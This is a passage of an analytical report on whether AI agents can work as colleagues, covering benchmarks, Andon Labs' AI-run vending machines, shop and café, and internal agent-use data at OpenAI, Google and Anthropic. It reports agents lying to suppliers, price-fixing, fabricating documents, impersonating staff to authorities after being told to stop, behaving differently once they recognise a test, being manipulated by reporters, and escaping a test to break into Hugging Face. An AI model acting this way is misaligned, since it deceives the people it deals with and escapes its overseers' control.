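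The tests also leave out several requirements for an AI colleague. They don't measure whether an agent can decide what needs doing, because the tasks are already written, and they give no credit for knowing when to ask questions. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the standard instructions included "Do not ask any questions", so an agent unsure of the client's preferences had to guess.

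AA-Briefcase could in principle test learning on the job, because later tasks in a project build on earlier ones. But agents currently do each task in a separate run, without seeing their earlier submissions, so an agent that misunderstood a project in week one could not learn from the mistake by week six.

How honestly a model reports on its work hardly affects its score. Graders judge the finished work, so GPT-5.5 would probably not have scored higher if it had disclosed that its picture did not show its 3D model. However, Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test from Harvey, a legal AI company, gives no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every criterion.

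When BankerToolBench required three consistent runs, GPT-5.4's success rate fell only from 16% to 13%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on a small set of tasks that it could do fairly dependably. METR found the same clustering in its own tests.

Failed attempts add to the cost of each acceptable result from an agent. Fable 5 cost about $31 per task on AA-Briefcase, much less than a professional would charge for a day's work. On the Remote Labor Index, it could spend up to $150 per project. Many attempts probably cost less, but if every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 when a professional did the work. A client who gave Fable 5 six projects would get about one acceptable result, and would have to check all six to find it.

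## Trials in which AI runs a business or project

Even the month-long office projects in AA-Briefcase specify what the agent should produce. In a few trials, researchers have instead given an agent a business or project, some money and a general aim, and let it decide what to do each day. Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, runs most of these trials. Its agents make money in simulations but lose it when they run real shops.

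### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are each easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over more than 20 million tokens, far more text than a model can hold at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it stopped managing the business sensibly, sometimes because it had misread the delivery schedule.

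Vending-Bench 2, the current version of the test, gives a model $500 to run a simulated business for a year and scores it on the money it has at the end. The added difficulties include suppliers who cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Wiblin put the typical result at $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515.

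Andon Labs estimates that a good human player could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. That figure assumes a strong strategy, and an ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less. According to Wiblin, the best strategy is to bargain suppliers down until the stock is almost free, then sell only high-margin items such as family-size bags of Doritos. Models miss it because they handle the daily orders without working out what would make the most money. Real suppliers would not give their stock away, so part of the shortfall is a failure to exploit the simulation. But deciding which products are worth selling is also part of managing a real shop.

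More ethical training seems to lower some scores. In *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Andon Labs rated that model better behaved than other recent Claude models but much worse at the game than Claude Opus 4.7. The game can reward ruthlessness. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 did well while promising refunds it never paid and fixing prices with a rival. Opus 4.8 had another handicap besides honesty. Andon Labs noted in a post collected by Backlist that Anthropic's own report on the model mentions weakness against agents that try to exploit it.

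Bad behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a competitor. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in the Arena, a version of the game in which several models compete. It still earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never agreed to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers, yet their averages ranged from only $9,235 to $14,428. Scruples therefore explain little of why models fall short of $63,000.

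Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, came only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. Some of its suspicion was reasonable, since the simulated suppliers do cheat. But a model that thinks it is being tested may not act as it would in a real shop, so a trial with real customers is better evidence, though slower and more expensive.

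### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic wanted to see whether a model could work for days or weeks without help. The company told Claudius it could sell more than snacks, and Claudius went on to sell engraved tungsten cubes. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, and staff talked it into steep discounts.

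The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts how Claudius insisted for 36 hours that it was a person who would meet customers at the machine in a red tie. When people caught it lying, it made up purchase orders. One person claimed to represent 164,000 Apple employees and swung a vote that Claudius had organised.

A similar machine for The Wall Street Journal went bankrupt. Futurism reported that its agent had $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters also manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

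Later results were better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales, but gave no profit figure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Petersson thought people could hardly run the office machine better. That is the most favourable verdict on any of the real businesses, but Petersson heads the company that runs the machine. An office is also an easy market, because the customers are there all day and have few other places to shop. Andon Labs' staff restock the machines and help with orders on request, for a fee.

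### The AI Village

The AI Village gives AI models real projects to manage, together or individually. They have had to raise money for charity, report breaking news, put on a live event, and adopt and clean a park in San Francisco. Wiblin, who reviewed the results in July 2026, found these among the main achievements of one to two years:

- $2,000 raised for charity
- 23 people at an event in Dolores Park
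- $200 worth of merchandise sold
- 39 participants recruited for an experiment that the agents had designed
- 98 subscribers to a newsletter.

Wiblin says this record would look thin on a CV. It is also hard to interpret, because the models, the projects and the technical setup kept changing. Earlier agents forgot what they were doing and needed people to rescue them. By July, the agents were much better at keeping track of their work, but they still spent far too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

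### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses with AI managers. An agent named Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Another agent, Mona, started out on Google's Gemini and runs Andon Café in Stockholm. The agents use the messaging app Slack to manage human staff, who make the coffee and serve the customers.

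The agents have done much of what it takes to open a business. Luna found decorators on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and wrote a staff handbook. Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. On most days it also ordered coffee and food on time.

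Neither business makes a profit.

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Money at opening, April 2026 | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Money left, summer 2026 | $2,000 | $64,000 |
| Latest report | Fewer than ten purchases on most days (November) | No customers when a reporter visited (September) |

The café's balance exaggerates its trading losses because, as PBS's *The barista is human* points out, much of the money went on setting it up. But trade seems to have fallen since then. By early July the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, or roughly $150 a day. Fewer than ten purchases a day would match that only if they averaged more than $15 each. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days the cost of running the model equals or exceeds the takings, even before the baristas' wages are counted.

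The shop lost $30,000 in about three months. Rent, at $7,500 a month, accounts for $22,500 of that. Andon Labs signed the lease, so Luna is not responsible for the rent, but the shop would have lost about $2,500 a month even without rent. Luna estimates that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even.

Andon Labs has recently begun to let models choose the business too. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, eight of the ventures, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The ventures are too new for these losses to mean much.

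### Why the agents fail

The failures have five main causes: forgetting, lack of strategy, poor priorities, invention and dishonesty. Some would be much easier to fix than others.

Forgetting is probably the easiest failure to fix, since software that put the right note in front of the agent at the right moment could prevent many lapses. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. When an employee kept arriving late and leaving the shop closed for hours, Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months without any result. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Mona also sometimes forgets the deadline for orders,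 which leaves the café without coffee or food.

Luna neglects long-term strategy, including what kind of shop to run, and a better memory would not fix this. According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), the shop stocks honey, incense, playing cards, candles of every size and scent, and books about mushrooms. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff and put them on sale. The neglect of strategy is hard to train away because no automatic check can quickly show whether a range of products will sell.

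Agents with poor priorities pursue a sensible aim at the expense of a more important one. In the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. By November the only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and customers who came in for lunch walked out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). A newer model from OpenAI was running the café by then but had not brought the pastries back. Mona had responded similarly to spoiled tomatoes, ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Luna updated the staff handbook after seeing an employee on a smartphone during a quiet spell, as Moneywise reports, but took months to deal with lateness that kept the shop closed.

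Agents tend to make things up when they lack a fact. Mona's application for outdoor seating included a floor plan it had invented. Luna told NBC in an interview why it had chosen a brand of tea for the shop, then emailed a correction within minutes: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff caught that mistake because they know the kitchen, but an official reading an invented floor plan doesn't know the premises.

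Dishonesty is different because the agent has the facts and misleads people anyway. When Mona sought an alcohol licence from real authorities, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee. Andon Labs told it to stop, and it tried again under another employee's name. In a simulated business with no real customers, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

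An employer can tolerate surplus candles, but an agent that impersonates staff could get the company into legal trouble, and better notes would not fix that problem. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, also objects to the burden these experiments place on outsiders. Neither the police who had to deal with Mona's sketch nor the people who received its emails marked "EMERGENCY" had agreed to take part.

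### How much weight these trials can bear

Two shops and a handful of vending machines are a very small sample, and no human manager is running the same business on the same budget for comparison. Wiblin thinks most new cafés close within a few years, so a loss in the first few months isn't unusual. The accounts alone therefore can't show that Mona is worse than a typical beginner. How the café lost its customers is more informative, since few beginners would respond to waste by leaving themselves almost nothing to sell at lunchtime.

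The AI managers may also be weaker than the losses suggest. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a shop that appears to have no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. The press coverage it attracts is free advertising that an ordinary gift shop would not get. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff, and its people sort out the staff's pay when Luna cancels a shift.

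However, Luna was still running on Sonnet 4.6 in August, when much stronger models were available. Nobody knows how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would run the shop. Changing the model part-way through, as Andon Labs did at the café, makes it harder to tell whether a bad month is due to the new model or to earlier decisions.

Running a business is also harder than most jobs, because an owner has to decide what to sell and to whom. A bookkeeper or support worker joins a company that has already made those choices, so an AI could work as a colleague well before one could run a profitable café. But some of these failures would disqualify an agent from simpler jobs too, since a bookkeeper also has to remember the rules and put true statements on official forms.

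If these shops turned a profit and competed successfully with human managers, Wiblin would treat that as major evidence of progress towards AI that can do entire jobs. One profitable business would not be enough, especially if Andon Labs starts many of them. If each of 20 ventures had a 5% chance of making a profit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

A convincing trial would open a dozen or more similar shops and randomly assign human and AI managers to them, with the same money, rent and staff. It would have to last at least a year, because a decision such as Mona's to stop buying pastries can look good for weeks. The accounts would need to include the cost of running the model and of every hour people spent fixing its mistakes. If the AI managers earned as much as the human ones under those conditions, without deceiving suppliers or officials, that would be strong evidence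 that an AI can be a working colleague, at least for this kind of work. A smaller sign could come sooner if Mona noticed that customers were leaving and started selling food again without a reminder.

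## What companies record when AI agents do their work

AI agents also work inside the companies that build them. Researchers there choose the tasks and step in when something goes wrong, so the agents have far more support than Andon Labs' shop managers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on this work in autumn 2026, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The figures are more realistic than most benchmark scores because they come from tasks that somebody needed done, but each company decides what to count and what to release.

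### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

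OpenAI's definition of an AI intern is much easier to meet than that of an AI colleague. Someone else has to define the task and direct the work, and the definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed. In October, a month after the announcement, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the intern's tasks take a few days. The intern sometimes succeeds at such work, but a researcher who delegates it should expect to step in.

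OpenAI estimates success rates with an AI agent that reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. This classifier, as OpenAI calls it, looks for evidence of how each task turned out and estimates how long a person would have needed. In its September report, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its charts that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

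Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks that are easy to judge from the record of a session, such as getting a program to run. If it takes months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, the record can't include the answer. The classifier can also be wrong. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human graders did. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

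In its November report, OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents complete more tasks if someone helps. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who answers one question halfway through may still save most of a day, but can't leave the agent alone all day and expect it to finish the work.

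The measured improvement also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix as models got better, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success on a fixed set of tasks has risen faster than the reported figures if researchers now delegate harder work, or more slowly if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

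### What OpenAI's agents do well and badly

The success rate varies more between kinds of work than it changed between March and October. The table combines figures from OpenAI itself with others from its November report, as reported by iXBT and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
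|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Programming comes last in the table, although it should be the agents' strongest subject because developers can train them on it with automatic checks. One possible reason is that code for serving models has to work inside a large existing system, while a coding exercise comes with everything the agent needs. Another is that the programming tasks may be longer. The table does not separate the kind of work from its length, so we can't tell how much each matters.

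A researcher's job includes the tasks at both ends of the table. An agent that notices when a training run has gone wrong but usually needs help to launch one does part of that job, and the researcher is still responsible for the rest.

At OpenAI, agents have taken over some of the work of helping researchers troubleshoot experiments. Several teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. This is good evidence of the shift because the researchers were free to keep asking their colleagues and chose to ask an agent.

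Agents have barely begun to decide what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up very little of the output in August. OpenAI measured this in tokens, which understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But interviews with staff support the finding. Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them, though models helped to carry them out. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones.

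Staff also think they are still better than AI agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last long. It matters a great deal for now because, TechRadar reports, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

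OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The tenth of researchers who used agents most reached at least $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, a working year of 250 days would cost $600,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and its own costs are presumably lower. Staff who don't pay for their agents may use them for work that isn't worth the price.

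By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at some point in the day, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Each day, agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. This isn't equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers, because several agents may be trying different solutions to one problem, and someone has to choose between their results.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team of ten that would rather have six people with agents than ten without must think that agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive (10 ÷ 6). The question was hypothetical, and the implied gain is smaller if teams expected to lose their least productive members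 first, but 1.67 is still a more plausible figure than 5.7.

Neither figure includes the staff and computing time lost to accidents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Although the accident didn't come from an agent's mistake on a researcher's assignment, the response took up staff and computing time. The effort that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the incident.

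### How much of Google's code needs a person

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute to the work. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

These figures are easy to confuse with the share of code that AI writes. Across Google, that share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. If an agent writes 90 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer writes the other ten, the change is 90% AI-written but still counts among the 88% that needed a person. The share of AI-written code could therefore approach 100% while almost every change still needed a person.

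The remaining 12% of changes are closer to the work of a colleague, but a person probably still read them, since human developers review Google's AI-generated code. If agents mostly handle small repairs on their own, these changes could also represent much less than 12% of the work.

Figures from other companies are harder still to interpret. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A programmer with such a target has a reason to use an agent even when making the change by hand would be quicker. Time saved is a better measure. Google says agents and developers completed one complicated code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. But migration is unusually clean work, much like the tasks in MirrorCode.

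### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, counts of code changes and internal staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

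METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

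Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts more weight on other explanations. Anthropic was behind the leading companies at first, so some of its rapid progress was catching up. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

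The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could instead suggest that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at its old rate. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures easily checked tasks. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

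Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, it worked mostly as an assistant and fell well short of being a colleague. METR found that agents made few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

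Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company equally faster.

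Both figures could be right. Suppose agents make researchers 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The 45% that agents don't speed up now fills nearly all of the working day, so making them even faster at the other 55% would save little more time.

Code output, too, has grown much more than progress. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that such an increase implies that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which would be false if agents write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

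Outsiders can't settle these questions because METR agreed to let Anthropic redact the roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. But METR has a record of challenging Anthropic's claims. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. It later judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

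OpenAI reports a smaller speedup than Anthropic. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch AI index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in how well its models predict text, but attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. All three companies have strong agents and use them heavily, so the agents alone probably don't explain why Anthropic sped up so much more than the others.

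### Naam's comparison of real work with benchmarks

Naam used the records from OpenAI and Google to challenge forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

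The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch AI index into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, so the true gap is probably bigger, but nobody has measured the nine hours directly.

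The comparison also depends on whose working time is being estimated. METR's task lengths are the times of skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated a specialist's time, its 16 minutes could correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take, so it may already be a newcomer's time, in which case no correction is needed.

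Errors in the estimated lengths also make the 80% horizon look too short. If an agent always succeeds at tasks shorter than an hour and always fails at longer ones, its true 80% horizon is an hour. But if a quarter of the tasks that the classifier labels as half-hour tasks really take more than an hour, the agent's recorded success rate on tasks with that label is 75%, so its 80% horizon appears to be under 30 minutes. Such errors are likely, because the classifier judges length from a record of the session, and METR's own experts often misjudge length by a large factor.

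Unclear requests have a similar effect. If one request in ten is impossible as written, even an agent that makes no mistakes would succeed only 90% of the time. Naam's adjustment is reasonable for measuring the model's ability. An employer might prefer the unadjusted figure, because handling vague instructions is part of most jobs and a good colleague would ask what the person meant.

The choice of tasks could raise or lower the result. Researchers may do the simplest tasks themselves, since explaining a five-minute job to an agent can take five minutes, and that would leave the agents with harder tasks. But researchers also keep the work they know an agent can't do, such as deciding what to research, so those tasks never count as failures. Unlike in METR's tests, people also sometimes step in before an agent has had time to recover from an error, which would turn a possible success into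 a recorded failure.

Naam's conclusions depend heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives rough time horizons at both 50% and 80%. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
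| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, though partly by luck, since the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. It also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found on checkable tasks in November.

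OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Better models can't fix an impossible request, and a task may seem easy to a person only because they know something the agent hasn't been told. Failures like these affect tasks of every length, so they limit the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Researchers may also be giving their agents harder short tasks than before.

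Naam is right that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours can't necessarily be trusted with several hours of real work. His 33-fold gap is much less certain, because differences in human speed and errors in the estimated task lengths could account for a large part of it. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by having its researchers time a random sample of the delegated tasks and grade the results without the classifier.

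### More code at other firms

For most employers, which don't train AI models, a randomised trial would be the best way to measure how much agents help. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. In a follow-up study, newer tools made programmers faster, but METR no longer trusts the method because some programmers refused to take part and others left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) quotes one participant who compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The study probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the measured one.

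Records from ordinary work avoid this problem, though they have no control group of people working without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra changes were not obviously worse. But developers can also meet such a target by splitting one change into two. A firm may also keep clumsy or unnecessary code, because it reverses a change only when somebody notices a serious problem.

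Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release than before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software in ways that the number of releases doesn't reflect. But if users had wanted many more features, downloads would probably have risen too.

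This resembles what happened at Anthropic, where code output rose eightfold while progress roughly doubled. Besides programming, making a product requires deciding what customers need, reviewing and testing changes, and persuading people to use the result. If agents speed up only the programming, unfinished work accumulates at the other stages, and the firm gains less from its agents than its programmers' output suggests.

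Companies that sell agents as "AI coworkers" tend to emphasise the stage of work that has sped up. Other firms can also use Codex, the agent behind much of OpenAI's data. Judging by OpenAI's records, it can work for hours on a written assignment, answer technical questions and monitor a long-running process, and it can do many such jobs at once. Buyers still have to choose the assignments, clear up misunderstandings and check results that may look more finished than they are.

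## Surveys of experts, forecasters and the public

Median dates for something like AGI range from 2027 to 2116 across recent surveys and forecasting platforms. Changing the wording of a question can move the median by decades, and the result also depends heavily on who answers.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel about AI every month. When the panel started in 2025, it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the public.

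In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did. AGI here means outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

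Without that assumption, the experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens in about 2057 or 2058 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. These conversions are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers. Still, the institute's heading, which reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the condition and makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

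The experts were also predicting whether a panel will agree that AGI exists. Some people already call current systems AGI and others strongly disagree, so a majority of the panel might agree years after a qualifying system appears, or before one does. The remaining 20% therefore covers both a century without AGI and one in which AGI exists but the panel never agrees that it does. An AI colleague could arrive much earlier because it has to do only one job.

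In the same wave, the experts' median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts therefore expect about two decades between fairly dependable work on day-long programming tasks and a panel majority agreeing that AGI exists. They seem to think that most of what AGI requires lies outside the kind of task METR uses.

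The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its survey from 19 May to 10 June. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results, which concern possible harms and don't replace the AGI dates from the eighth wave.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known earlier survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They described full automation in two ways:

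- For machines that can do every task better than people, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.
- For the full automation of labour, which means every occupation, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

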